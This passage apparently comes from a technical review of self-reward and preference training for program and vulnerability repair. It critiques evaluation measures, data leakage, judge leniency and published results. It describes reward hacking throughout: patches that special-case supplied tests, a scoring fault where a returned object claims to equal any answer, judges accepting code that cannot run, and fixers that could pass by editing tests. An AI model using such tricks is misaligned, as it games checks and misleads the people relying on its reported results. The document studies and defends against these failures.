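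Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that the effect of random rewards can change as a single model develops. They used random rewards to train saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from different stages of its original training. Early versions barely improved on newly generated arithmetic problems. For twelve versions from a later stage, which used more specialised data, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Some runs from this stage also improved on the Python exercises in MBPP, the closest of these results to program repair.

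Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three candidates: GRPO's clipping rule, memorised test answers and the strength of the starting model. The clipping rule limits how much an update can raise a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Shao and colleagues argue that this reinforces the model's existing tendencies even when rewards are random. Chen and colleagues found that the limit applied to at most 0.2 percent of tokens in their Qwen runs, and that the model often improved without clipping.

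DPO has no such clipping rule, so these results don't predict what random labels will do to pairs of patches. But a repair team can't rule the effect out from the model's family alone, so it has to run the control on the model it is training. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends both this kind of control and testing on several model families.

### Seeds and unseen bugs

The same training procedure can give very different results with different random seeds. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a version of OLMo-2 sixteen times on stored answers with random rewards, starting from 13.5 percent accuracy. The best run finished at 80 percent, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. The average and spread over all runs are more informative than the best run, which alone would have made random rewards look extremely effective. The control runs need as many seeds as the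 self-reward runs.

Memorised answers can also make an uninformative reward look useful. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that uninformative rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

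*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the same model on new arithmetic problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains. Memorisation can't explain every case, because Mao and colleagues' large gains were also on newly generated problems.

The safest test bugs are ones that developers fixed after the model's training data ended, in projects that the self-reward training didn't use. Splitting bugs at random is weaker, because near-copies of one fix can end up in both the training and test sets. At least one repair dataset has had test data leak into training.

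### Five measures of repair

A team also has to decide what counts as a repair. Each of the common measures can be wrong about a leap-year patch:

| Measure | Example patch | Result | What the patch does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap (BLEU) | `return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 != 0)` | 87 out of 100 | Leaves 1900 wrong and breaks 2000 |
| Exact match | `return (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0) and year % 4 == 0` | Reject | Works for every year |
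| Compilation | `return False` | Accept | Never finds a leap year |
| Supplied tests | `return year == 2024` | Accept | Finds only one leap year |
| Stronger hidden tests | `return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year == 2000)` | Accept | Fails for 1600 and 2400 |

The first patch differs from the developer's fix by a single operator and scores 87 on BLEU, while the correct patch from the earlier example scores only 49. A model can therefore raise its BLEU score by copying the style of human fixes without repairing more bugs. Exact match underestimates a model whose fixes are correct but differ from the developer's.

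Checking that patches compile is quick and needs no tests. It can warn of a problem, but it doesn't measure repair. The supplied tests check only three years, so a patch can pass by special-casing one of them. The hidden tests in the table add 2000 and 2100, which catches that shortcut and the overfitted patch but misses a patch that special-cases 2000.

Hidden tests are the best of these automatic measures if neither the model nor its training reward has used them. People should still compare a sample of the passing patches with the developers' fixes to catch patches that overfit the tests.

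### A high score for code that cannot run

A judge's score can stay high even when most of the code can't run. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) repeated an evaluation of three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 421 Python problems from HumanEval and MBPP. These were the starting model, a version trained with GRPO on test results, and a version trained with GRPO on verdicts from a larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The same judge scored their answers in the evaluation, with the reference solution in its prompt.

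In the first run, about 0.4 percent of each model's answers were empty or had invalid syntax. Fetanat later downloaded the released models and generated 128 new answers per problem. The rate stayed at 0.4 percent for the starting model but rose to 63.04 percent for the test-trained model and 66.90 percent for the judge-trained one. Nearly all the invalid answers had an extra or mismatched closing bracket, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`.

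The judge accepted 60.56 percent of the judge-trained model's invalid answers. The table compares the judge's scores with the results of running the code. In the syntax-check column, an accepted answer counts only if Python can parse it.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model, judge (%) | Judge-trained, judge (%) | Judge-trained, judge and syntax check (%) | Starting model, tests (%) | Judge-trained, tests (%) |
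|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.12 | 68.10 | 27.59 | 33.74 | 11.42 |
| 32 | 96.10 | 93.95 | 58.74 | 42.88 | 24.73 |
| 128 | 97.15 | 96.44 | 66.51 | 44.18 | 28.27 |

With one attempt, the judge scored the damaged model 16 points below the starting model. With 128 attempts, the judge's scores for the two models differed by 0.7 points, with a confidence interval that included zero, but their test scores still differed by almost 16 points.

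Fetanat could not determine whether the damage to the answers came from the stored model files, the way the software loaded them or the generation settings. The original records contain no checksums, which are short codes computed from the files that would reveal any change to them. The test-trained model had almost the same damage, and the first run's answers were fine, so the study doesn't show that training on a judge's verdicts caused reward hacking.

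The test scores are also too low. The MBPP prompts didn't give the function name that the tests expected, so a correct function with another name failed. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers from the starting model, its pass@128 rose from 12.45 to 79.38 percent. Much of the difference between the judge's score of 96.44 percent and the test score of 28.27 percent may therefore come from names. The syntax check doesn't depend on names, and it alone lowers the judge's score to 66.51 percent, because for about 30 percent of problems every answer the judge accepted failed this check.

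A controlled test gave a similar result. Fetanat added an extra bracket to nearly all the starting model's answers, which left none that Python could parse. The judge's pass@32 fell only from 96.2 to 91.9 percent.

### Why many attempts flatter a lax judge

Suppose every patch is wrong and the judge accepts each with probability f, independently of the others. Its pass@k is then the chance that it accepts at least one of k wrong patches:

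1 − (1 − f)^k.

| False acceptance per attempt | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 80.6% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 27.5% | 72.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 12.0% |

If a judge's errors were independent, one that rejects 95 percent of wrong patches would give a near-perfect pass@128 to a model that never repairs anything. In practice, a judge's errors on one bug tend to be related, which usually inflates the score less, but extra attempts can still only add acceptances. A judge-based score should be reported with the acceptance rate for single patches, and models should be compared on pass@1 as well as any larger k.

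### The same answers under different scorers

An independent scorer helps only if the score before training leaves room for improvement. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, Fetanat (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five kinds of reward and compared scorers on the same saved answers. On mathematics, training raised pass@32 by 28 to 33 points under all five scorers. For any one trained model, their estimates differed by no more than 1.1 points.

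On code, only two judges gave usable results. The strong judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the weak one was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model the policy started from. Fetanat chose a weak judge from the policy's own family to expose any self-preference. Both judges had access to the reference solution, so even the weak judge did not rely only on its own knowledge.

The starting model already scored 95.96 percent with the strong judge and 95.49 percent with the weak one, which left room for gains of about 4 points. The measured gains in pass@32 were much smaller:

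| Reward used in training | Gain by strong judge (points) | Gain by weak judge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judge, first seed | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Strong judge, second seed | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| Weak judge | 0.24 | 0.71 |

Out of 421 problems, these gains amount to between one and six extra. The weak judge gave the model trained on its own verdicts a larger gain than the strong judge did, as would be expected from self-preference or reward hacking, but the difference is only two problems.

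Fetanat withheld every test-based code score for the trained models, and dropped the three models whose code rewards came from running tests. An audit had found four faults in the scoring software, all of which could make wrong code pass:

- The software defined HumanEval's checking function but never called it.
- It stored the tests for APPS problems as text and never ran them.
- Several analysis scripts counted a program as correct if it passed more than half of its tests.
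- A program could return an object that claimed to equal any expected answer.

Fetanat fixed the faults but didn't publish corrected scores. A later version of the software excluded problems whose tests it couldn't extract safely, but the saved scores were calculated before that change. The records also didn't include the judges' verdicts on individual problems, so Fetanat couldn't recalculate the judges' scores on the remaining problems. The study therefore doesn't show whether training improved the code.

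Simple checks before training would catch most faults of this kind. For every bug, the developer's fix should pass the tests and the original program should fail them. A patch that exits before the tests run or returns an object that compares equal to everything should also fail.

Saving a verdict for each bug also makes small gains easier to assess. Suppose that, on 300 test bugs, the trained model repairs 30 that the starting model missed but fails on 20 that the starting model repaired. The net gain is 10 bugs, or 3.3 points. Its standard error is about √(30 + 20), or 7 bugs, so a 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 4 bugs to a gain of 24. This calculation needs the counts of 30 and 20, which can't be worked out from the two models' totals.

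### What to log each round

A self-reward run needs a fixed set of monitoring bugs with hidden tests, which the training never uses. After each round, the team should record:

- the share of patches that parse or compile
- the judge's average score and its acceptance rate for single patches
- the share of single patches that pass the hidden tests, along with pass@k
- the number of different patches per bug and their average length
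- the share of bugs that produce a preference pair
- the patches themselves, with the judge's inputs and verdicts
- the sampling settings, software versions, prompt template and a checksum of the model.

The team should stop the run at once if the share of patches that parse falls suddenly. In Fetanat's replay, any alarm threshold between 1 and 50 percent invalid code would have separated the damaged models from the healthy one. The fault may lie in the files or settings, so the team should check those before concluding that the reward is the cause.

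The main warning sign of reward hacking is that the judge accepts more and more patches while the hidden tests show no improvement. Zhou's maths experiment showed the same pattern, with a different independent check in place of hidden tests. A single round can mislead when the monitoring set is small. With 200 bugs and a 30 percent pass rate, the standard error of the pass rate is about 3 points. One reasonable rule is to pause training after the first round that shows the pattern, test more samples or more bugs, and return to the last good model if the pattern holds.

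If the policy's patches become less varied and pass@k on the hidden tests also falls, that is a reason to stop training, since the policy may be losing correct patches that it used to find. If the judge's scores bunch near the top and few bugs still produce a preference pair, the policy will learn little from another round.

Because the team uses the monitoring bugs to decide when to stop, the chosen model's score on them will tend to be too high. The final comparison with continued SFT and random labels needs a separate set of bugs that nobody has used to make decisions during the run.

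## Self-generated wrong patches against supervised training in vulnerability repair

Jiao and colleagues trained small models to repair vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker can exploit. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with MUSSEL, which they describe as self-reward feedback learning. The comparison tests whether a model learns more when training also uses its own wrong patches. After they removed leaked test data from the training set, MUSSEL reproduced the developer's fix in about three more of the 1,612 test cases than SFT did with one output format, and in about 48 more with another.

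### Who writes the patches and who judges them

The data are vulnerable C and C++ functions from 1,754 projects, each paired with the fix that developers committed on GitHub. Of these pairs, 3,872 are for training, 316 for validation and 1,612 for testing. Training has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a code model on the developers' fixes, typically for more than 8 epochs (passes through the data).
2. Sample several patches for each training bug from the fine-tuned model.
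3. Compare each patch with the developer's fix, and label it correct or wrong.
4. Train the model, typically for more than 14 further epochs, to prefer one correct patch over three to nine wrong ones.

The method uses the model to generate wrong patches and the developer's reference patch to judge them, so the model never grades a patch. The input also marks the lines that the developer changed, which shows the model where the bug is. To use the method on an unfixed bug, a team would need another tool to find the lines to change.

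Researchers have practical reasons for judging generated patches against reference patches. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SeCuRepair* that large vulnerability datasets lack the build environments and tests needed to run patches. They also consider language-model judges unreliable for this task, since even strong models often fail to tell a vulnerable function from its patched version. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends rewarding similarity to a reference when running the code gives no usable signal.

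The disadvantage is that training can make a correct patch less probable if it is written differently from the developer's. Jiao and colleagues don't specify how closely a patch has to match the developer's. Using more wrong patches per bug increases this risk. If 1 in 20 of the non-matching patches is correct, a set of three has a 14 percent chance of including at least one correct patch, and a set of nine has a 37 percent chance.

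### A DPO loss with several wrong patches

MUSSEL changes DPO to compare the chosen patch with k rejected patches at once instead of one. For one bug, the printed loss is

L = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β · Σ γᵢ · log( π(yᵢ⁻|x) / π₀(yᵢ⁻|x) ) + λ · L_SFT ).

Most of the symbols are the same as in DPO. The new ones are:

- yᵢ⁻ is the i-th wrong patch.
- γᵢ is that patch's weight. The weights add up to 1.
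- L_SFT is the ordinary SFT loss on the correct patch.
- λ sets the strength of the SFT term. Jiao and colleagues used λ = 0.5 and β = 0.2.

Because the weights add up to 1, the loss depends on the weighted average of the wrong patches' log-ratios. Suppose the correct patch has a log-ratio of +2, and three equally weighted wrong patches have −6, 0 and +1. Leaving out the SFT term, the loss is 0.39. The last wrong patch is now 2.7 times as probable as it was under the frozen copy, and paired alone with the correct patch, it would give a loss of 0.60. The average hides this increase because the first wrong patch became much less probable.

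The SFT term has the wrong sign in the printed formula. For a single bug, L_SFT is −log π(y⁺|x), which rises as the correct patch becomes less probable. Inside the log-sigmoid, a higher L_SFT lowers the total loss, so the term would train the model to make the correct patch less likely. With the published settings, this effect would outweigh the preference term, because the coefficient of log π(y⁺|x) inside the sigmoid is β − λ = 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

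The usual way to combine the two losses is to add λ · L_SFT outside the logarithm, and the training code probably did something similar. When Jiao and colleagues removed the SFT term, the model reproduced fewer fixes, which would be surprising if the term had been lowering the correct patch's probability.

The printed weights also contradict the explanation in the text. They are

γᵢ = e^(Dᵢ) / Σ e^(Dⱼ),

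where Dᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the i-th wrong patch and the correct one. Jiao and colleagues write that training prioritises wrong patches whose distributions are close to the correct patch's, but this formula gives the most weight to the most distant ones. For two wrong patches with divergences of 0.5 and 2, the weights are 0.18 and 0.82. A minus sign in front of D would swap them.

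The version in the text makes more sense for repair, because a near miss such as the overfitted leap-year patch is a more useful example than garbled code. It is also unclear how Jiao and colleagues calculated the divergence, which compares whole distributions, from the probabilities of single patches. The printed formula for ordinary DPO has an error too, so the training code would be a better basis for repeating the experiment.

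### Results without the leaked fixes

The table shows exact-match scores, in percent, for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B after Jiao and colleagues removed the leaked data. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older reinforcement learning method that GRPO simplifies.

| Training | Original format | New format, full fine-tuning | New format, LoRA | Whole function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.71 | 10.21 | 1.25 | 5.56 |
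| SFT, then PPO | 8.79 | 7.71 | 0.91 | 5.32 |
| SFT, then DPO | 12.13 | 11.29 | 4.03 | 6.25 |
| MUSSEL, 3 wrong patches | 12.15 | 11.34 | 4.27 | 8.56 |
| MUSSEL, 5 wrong patches | 12.28 | 11.64 | 4.65 | 10.19 |
| MUSSEL, 7 wrong patches | 12.15 | 12.86 | 5.73 | 11.34 |
| MUSSEL, 9 wrong patches | 12.90 | 13.17 | 6.34 | 12.26 |

In the original format, the model writes only the changed code and labels each edit as an addition, a deletion or a modification. The new format treats every edit as a modification, which Jiao and colleagues expected to suit language models better. Full fine-tuning can change all the model's parameters, while LoRA freezes them and trains small added matrices. In the last column, the model rewrites the whole function and has to find the bug itself.

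In the original format, MUSSEL shows essentially no improvement over SFT. Its best version gained 0.19 points, or about three test cases, and the other three scored below SFT. Even if the best version and SFT had disagreed on only nine cases, with MUSSEL right on six and SFT on three, the standard error of the difference would be three cases, as large as the gain.

The gain in the new format is more convincing. With full fine-tuning, MUSSEL reproduced about 48 more fixes than SFT, and ordinary DPO accounts for about 17 of those. The largest possible standard error, which assumes that MUSSEL and SFT never reproduced the same fix, is about 19 cases, so the gain is unlikely to come from the choice of test cases alone. However, the new format made SFT worse, and MUSSEL's best score in it is only about seven cases above SFT's score in the original format.

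MUSSEL gained about 82 cases over SFT with LoRA and about 108 with whole functions, but SFT was much weaker in both set-ups. Across the four columns, MUSSEL helped least where SFT scored highest. A model that makes more mistakes may have more to learn from them. Or SFT may have left these models undertrained, so almost any further training would have helped. Ordinary DPO alone more than tripled the LoRA score, which fits both explanations.

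These counts are approximate. Several of the published percentages, including SFT's 10.21, don't correspond to a whole number of the 1,612 test cases.

Jiao and colleagues also report several similarity measures, most of which favour MUSSEL more clearly than exact match does. In the original format, for instance, all four versions of MUSSEL beat SFT on BLEU. But BLEU depends heavily on the output format. Switching to the new format raised SFT's score from 38.8 to 58.7, even though the model reproduced fewer fixes.

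Data-flow match, which compares how values pass through the code, is misleading in another way. The untrained model scored highest in the original format, at 49.0, without reproducing any fixes, while MUSSEL scored 47.0 and SFT 42.3. Exact match rejects many good patches, but a model can't score well on it without writing fixes.

### Larger gains with leaked data

MUSSEL's strongest results come from data with known leaks. Jiao and colleagues found 243 of the test cases in a collection of about 500,000 bug fixes used to pre-train earlier repair systems, and 126 in the fine-tuning data. Together these make up 22.89 percent of the test set, so a model could score that much just by memorising the leaked fixes.

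To compare MUSSEL with earlier systems under the same conditions, the researchers first left the leaked data in:

| Model | SFT (%) | MUSSEL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 16.09 | 24.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 19.66 | 26.67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.16 | 27.66 |

DeepSeek-Coder gained 8.16 points, or about 132 test cases. These runs seem to have used five wrong patches per bug. With the same format and number of wrong patches but without the leaks, MUSSEL scored 0.43 points below SFT. Jiao and colleagues don't report leak-free results for the other two models.

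Memorisation probably accounts for much of the difference. Preference training shows the model the correct patch for every training bug again in each of its 14 or more epochs. If some of those patches are also test answers, the model has more chances to memorise them than it had during SFT.

The leaked and clean results may differ in more than the leak. Jiao and colleagues describe a general set-up with LoRA for SFT and "full-parameter adapter fine-tuning" for the preference stage, but they give the tuning method for individual results only in the new format. There, the choice of method changed SFT's score from 10.21 to 1.25 percent. If the leaked and clean runs in the original format used different methods, that could also have affected the gain.

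### What each part of the method adds

Jiao and colleagues removed parts of MUSSEL one at a time, using the new format, full fine-tuning and five wrong patches per bug. The last column shows the approximate change in the number of reproduced fixes compared with the full method.

| Version | BLEU | Exact match (%) | Change in test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.74 | 11.64 | – |
| Without the SFT term | 60.41 | 10.35 | −21 |
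| Without extra wrong patches | 59.75 | 11.29 | −6 |
| Without the divergence weights | 58.29 | 9.82 | −29 |
| SFT only | 58.67 | 10.21 | −23 |

The extra wrong patches are MUSSEL's main idea, but removing them reduced the score by only about six cases. The version without them has exactly the same scores as ordinary DPO, so the two are probably one run listed twice. If that DPO run also had no SFT term, the comparison measures the effect of removing both the extra patches and the SFT term.

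The SFT term mattered more. Without it, MUSSEL reproduced only about two more fixes than SFT alone. Much of the benefit may therefore come from continuing to train on the developers' fixes while also training against the wrong patches. Jiao and colleagues don't report an experiment that kept the SFT term but dropped every wrong patch, which would show how much the fixes contribute by themselves.

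Without the weights, MUSSEL did worse than SFT, possibly because removing them left a plain sum in which the wrong patches together counted five times as much as before. The training loss would then depend far more on making wrong patches unlikely than on making the correct one likely. Equal weights of one fifth would have been a better test of whether the divergence matters.

### The missing SFT control

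By the estimate used earlier for DPO, MUSSEL's second stage uses about 23 times as much compute per bug as its SFT stage. Each SFT example takes three units of compute, and each patch in preference training takes four. Each bug has one correct patch and nine wrong ones, so it takes 40 units per epoch, or 560 over 14 epochs, compared with 24 for 8 epochs of SFT. Sampling the wrong patches adds about 0.3 seconds per patch on a consumer graphics card.

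Continuing SFT with the same amount of compute would show whether the wrong patches were a worthwhile use of it. The extra SFT might not have helped, since Jiao and colleagues used validation results to decide how long to run SFT. Ordinary DPO also trained further on the correct patches, and it did slightly worse than SFT in the original format. This control is still important because of the ablation of the SFT term.

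Jiao and colleagues also report no results from training with different random seeds. The gain of 48 cases is larger than the expected error from the choice of test cases, but another run might give a different gain. They chose nine wrong patches because the improvement in BLEU levelled off at about that number, but don't say whether they measured this on the validation or test set. If they used the test set, the scores for nine wrong patches are probably a little too high.

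They also didn't report compiling any patches or running tests on them, although they give compilation failures as a reason for developing the method. An extra exact match means the model reproduced one more of the developers' changes. The results don't show how many of the patches that didn't match would have removed the vulnerability.

### When the developer's fix is a poor answer key

Reproducing the developer's change is weaker evidence of repair if the change didn't fix the vulnerability. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) examined the source of MUSSEL's data, a combination of the Big-Vul and CVEfixes datasets. They checked samples for ten of the most dangerous kinds of vulnerability and found that 56 percent had incorrect labels, 44 percent were incomplete, and 31 percent were both accurate and complete. In some samples, correct code was labelled as faulty, and others contained only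 part of the fix.

Two of the examples that Jiao and colleagues use to illustrate MUSSEL may have this problem. Both are labelled as buffer errors, in which a program reads or writes outside its allocated memory. In one, the developer's change replaces a call to `vpx_memcpy` with `memcpy`, which also copies memory, and nothing in the function suggests that this would make it safer.

In the other example, the developer's change replaces the type name `struct twopass_rc` with `TWO_PASS`. The SFT model wrote `two_pass_rc_t`, and MUSSEL wrote `TWO_PASS`. Jiao and colleagues present this as precise repair, but `TWO_PASS` doesn't appear in the faulty function. The model had probably seen the name elsewhere, perhaps in another function from the same project. Yadav and Wilson first noticed the leakage in this data because models made repairs that required information found only in the fixed code.

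Removing exact duplicates doesn't prevent a model from learning names and habits from other functions in the same project. Yang and colleagues retrained three earlier repair models on Big-Vul, keeping all of a project's functions in the same training, validation or test set. Exact-match scores were about 88 to 90 percent lower than with a random split. In their main experiments with separate projects, every model scored below 5 percent.

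MUSSEL uses an existing split that allows the same project to appear in both training and test data, so its clean scores may still depend partly on knowledge of particular projects. SFT has the same advantage but may benefit less from it, because preference training gives the model more exposure to each project's code, which could help it reproduce other changes from that project.

### Later work on vulnerability repair

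No independent replication of MUSSEL appears to have come out by December 2026. The closest later method is Yang and colleagues' SeCuRepair, which also trains a model on its own patches and scores them against the developer's fix. After SFT on reasoning and patches from a larger model, the model writes eight patches per bug and is trained on them with GRPO. The reward is the average of the similarity scores for wording and code structure described earlier, or zero if the patch doesn't parse. The broken leap-year patch would earn nothing, while the overfitted one would still get partial credit for resembling the correct fix.

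Their tests used projects that were not in the training data, a clear improvement on MUSSEL's. The main measure was CodeBLEU, which combines matches in wording, syntax and data flow. After reinforcement learning, the score rose from 29.6 to 36.1 on Big-Vul and from 25.9 to 31.3 on a second dataset. But the reward also scores wording, syntax and data flow, so the model had trained on much of what the test measured. The reinforcement learning also ran for up to 20 epochs after three epochs of SFT, again without an SFT control of equal compute.

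Yang and colleagues also asked four security experts to rate how closely 309 patches matched the developers' fixes in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. SeCuRepair averaged 2.83 and GPT-4o 2.63. The experts gave the top rating to only 31 of SeCuRepair's patches and 19 of GPT-4o's. They didn't rate the version trained with SFT alone, so the study can't show whether reinforcement learning improved the patches.

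Supervised methods have also improved on plain SFT. In *VulKey*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to predict what kind of repair a vulnerability needs, such as adding a particular check, and included the prediction in the repair model's prompt. On 435 vulnerabilities, this raised exact match from 23.9 percent with plain SFT to 31.5 percent. A vulnerability counted as repaired if any of 100 patches matched, so these scores aren't comparable with MUSSEL's, which come from single attempts.

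General-purpose coding agents have also become much better at this task. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, the best set-ups correctly patched about 45 of 63 vulnerabilities, compared with 33 for an agent from 2025. It is unclear whether MUSSEL's method would help models this strong, since the largest model Jiao and colleagues trained with it had 1.7 billion parameters.

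There is better evidence that a larger model can learn from its own attempts when they are judged by running the code. Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Building*, trained Gemma-4-31B with GRPO on real vulnerabilities. A patch earned a reward only if the project built and an input that had triggered the vulnerability no longer did so. To catch patches that merely blocked that input, the researchers also tried variants of it and checked that the program still ran on ordinary inputs.

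On 200 vulnerabilities in SEC-bench, a benchmark that also runs the patched code, the model's success rate rose from 45.5 to 57.5 percent, a gain of about 24 repairs. None of the training projects appeared in the benchmark. On two smaller benchmarks, the rate rose from 40.2 to 53.7 percent and from 5.3 to 17.0 percent.

Lbath and colleagues didn't compare this training with SFT on the developers' fixes for the same vulnerabilities. They got a larger improvement without changing the model's parameters, by having another AI model read records of the agent's attempts and revise the agent's tools and instructions. This raised the success rate on SEC-bench to at least 77 percent.

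## Evidence from other kinds of program repair

MUSSEL took its labels from developers' fixes, but studies of ordinary bugs mostly take theirs from tests or from a verifier, a model that grades patches without running them. In two of these studies, the model also writes the bugs. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model break and repair whole software projects. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) did the same with short Python programs and added a set of reference bugs to keep the model's bugs realistic.

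Three papers trained verifiers on test results and then used the verifiers' scores to train repair models: *BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) and *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025). *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) used checklists to choose among finished patches. *Direct Repair Optimization* (Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas, 2025) trained small models to repair students' programs.

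In all seven studies, the repair model wrote the patches that received the verdicts. The other answers differ:

| Study | Who wrote the bugs | Where the verdict came from | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The model, plus 900 reference bugs | Supplied tests | About 15 points, but SFT made the model worse |
| Wei and colleagues | The model, by damaging developers' code | The project's own tests | Not reported |
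| Li and colleagues | Developers | Verifiers trained on test results | 17.3 points, after further training |
| Shum and colleagues | Mostly developers | Tests plus a verifier trained on test results | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | Developers | A verifier trained on test results | Not reported |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Developers | Checklists by Claude, graded by GPT-5 | No repair training |
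| Koutcheme and colleagues | Students | Supplied tests and closeness to the student's code | Roughly level, measured on explanations and hints |

None of the seven trained a repair model on its own unaided verdicts, so none could compare that method with SFT.

### Bugs that nobody would write

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO in two roles. As the bug writer, the model receives a task description and a correct program, and edits the program to make at least one supplied test fail. As the fixer, it receives the description, the faulty program and the test output, and makes four repair attempts. The fixer gets a reward for each attempt that passes every test. The bug writer gets a reward of 1 if one, two or three of the four attempts succeed, and -0.2 if all or none do. It gets -1 for an invalid bug, such as one that leaves every test passing.

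The tests can confirm that a program is broken, but not that a person would make that mistake. In the leap-year function, adding a line that returns False whenever the year's digits add up to 8 would make the function fail the test for 2024. This counts as a valid bug and may be hard enough to earn the full reward, but practising on it would teach the fixer little about real mistakes.

To see whether self-play drifts towards bugs like this, Choi and colleagues built a benchmark with four faulty programs for each of 127 tasks. Two were failed solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b, and a third was a failed solution by GPT-5-mini that a person then edited. For the fourth, the "human" bug, annotators put one to four small faults into a correct program, so these bugs are also planted.

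Anchored self-play uses 900 reference bugs from the same four sources, but on separate tasks. The fixer trains directly on some of them. The bug writer gets a bonus when its edit resembles the reference edits, as measured by an embedding model. The table shows the percentage of bugs repaired with one attempt per bug.

| Training | Human | Human-edited | Qwen 7B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
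| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 46.5 | 18.1 | 10.2 | 11.0 | 21.5 |
| Rewards for writing new code | 55.8 | 30.8 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 24.0 |
| Fixer only, frozen bug writer | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
| Plain self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

Anchoring raised the average by 7.0 points over plain self-play, or about 36 more repairs out of 508. About 27 of those were on the two kinds of model-written bug, and only two were on human-written bugs. The reference set included mistakes by those same two models, so the gain partly reflects practice on the kinds of bug tested. The two halves of the method added little on their own, with 0.4 points from mixing in reference bugs and 1.8 from the similarity bonus.

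The evidence that plain self-play harms repair of human bugs is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The fix rate on these bugs rose and later fell during training, but the score in the main results is 5.4 points above the untrained model's. Another comparison in the paper gives only 31.7 percent for what appears to be the same method. Choi and colleagues used separate validation tasks to choose checkpoints, so the higher score in the main results may come from before the decline and the 31.7 percent from after it, but they don't explain the difference.

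The comparison with SFT is also flawed, perhaps because SFT was badly tuned. It used correct solutions to bugs from all four sources, which gave it outside information similar to what anchored self-play had, yet it left the model 4.3 points worse than before. DebugBench, a set of 1,340 faulty Python programs that none of these models had trained on, allows a fairer comparison. There, SFT raised the fix rate from 55.0 to 56.0 percent, while plain self-play raised it to 58.7 and anchored self-play to 60.3. Anchored self-play therefore beat SFT by 4.3 points on DebugBench, compared with 15 points on the main benchmark.

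The table also shows that training the same model to write new code, with test results as the reward, raised its code-writing success from 21.7 to 31.8 percent but lowered its average fix rate. The gains that DSTC and ZeroCoder report from self-written tests may therefore not carry over to repair, because both measured only code writing.

With ten attempts per bug, anchored self-play raised the chance of at least one success from 43.8 to 57.2 percent, compared with 48.3 percent for plain self-play. The anchored model was therefore finding repairs it had rarely or never found before, as well as making its usual repairs more often.

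### Breaking and repairing whole projects

Self-play SWE-RL works on complete projects, where the model has to find the faulty code and may need to change several files. Wei and colleagues gave the model projects with their dependencies installed, but no bug reports and no instructions for running the tests. Each round of training has six steps:

1. The model explores the project, finds tests that pass, and writes a script that runs them and a program that reads the results.
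2. It breaks the code, either by deleting parts of it or by undoing changes recorded in the project's history.
3. It removes or weakens tests so that the remaining ones no longer reveal the bug.
4. The system checks that the original code passes the chosen tests, that the broken code fails some of them, and that every changed file contributes to the failure.
5. The same model, now in the role of fixer, receives the broken project and the test changes it has to satisfy. The system deletes the project's history so that the fixer can't look up the original code.
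6. The system applies the fixer's patch, restores the original test files and runs them. The patch earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

Restoring the test files prevents the fixer from earning a reward by editing the tests, and it means the verdict comes from tests that developers wrote. The model chooses which tests to use. The method doesn't need human-written bug reports, but it does need a working project with a useful test suite.

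When a repair fails, the system can use the resulting code as a new bug to fix. If the fixer wrote the overfitted leap-year patch and it failed a test for the year 2000, a later attempt would start from the code with that patch applied. The model then trains on repairing its own mistake, whereas MUSSEL would use the same patch as a rejected answer. None of the published ablations shows how much these bugs contribute.

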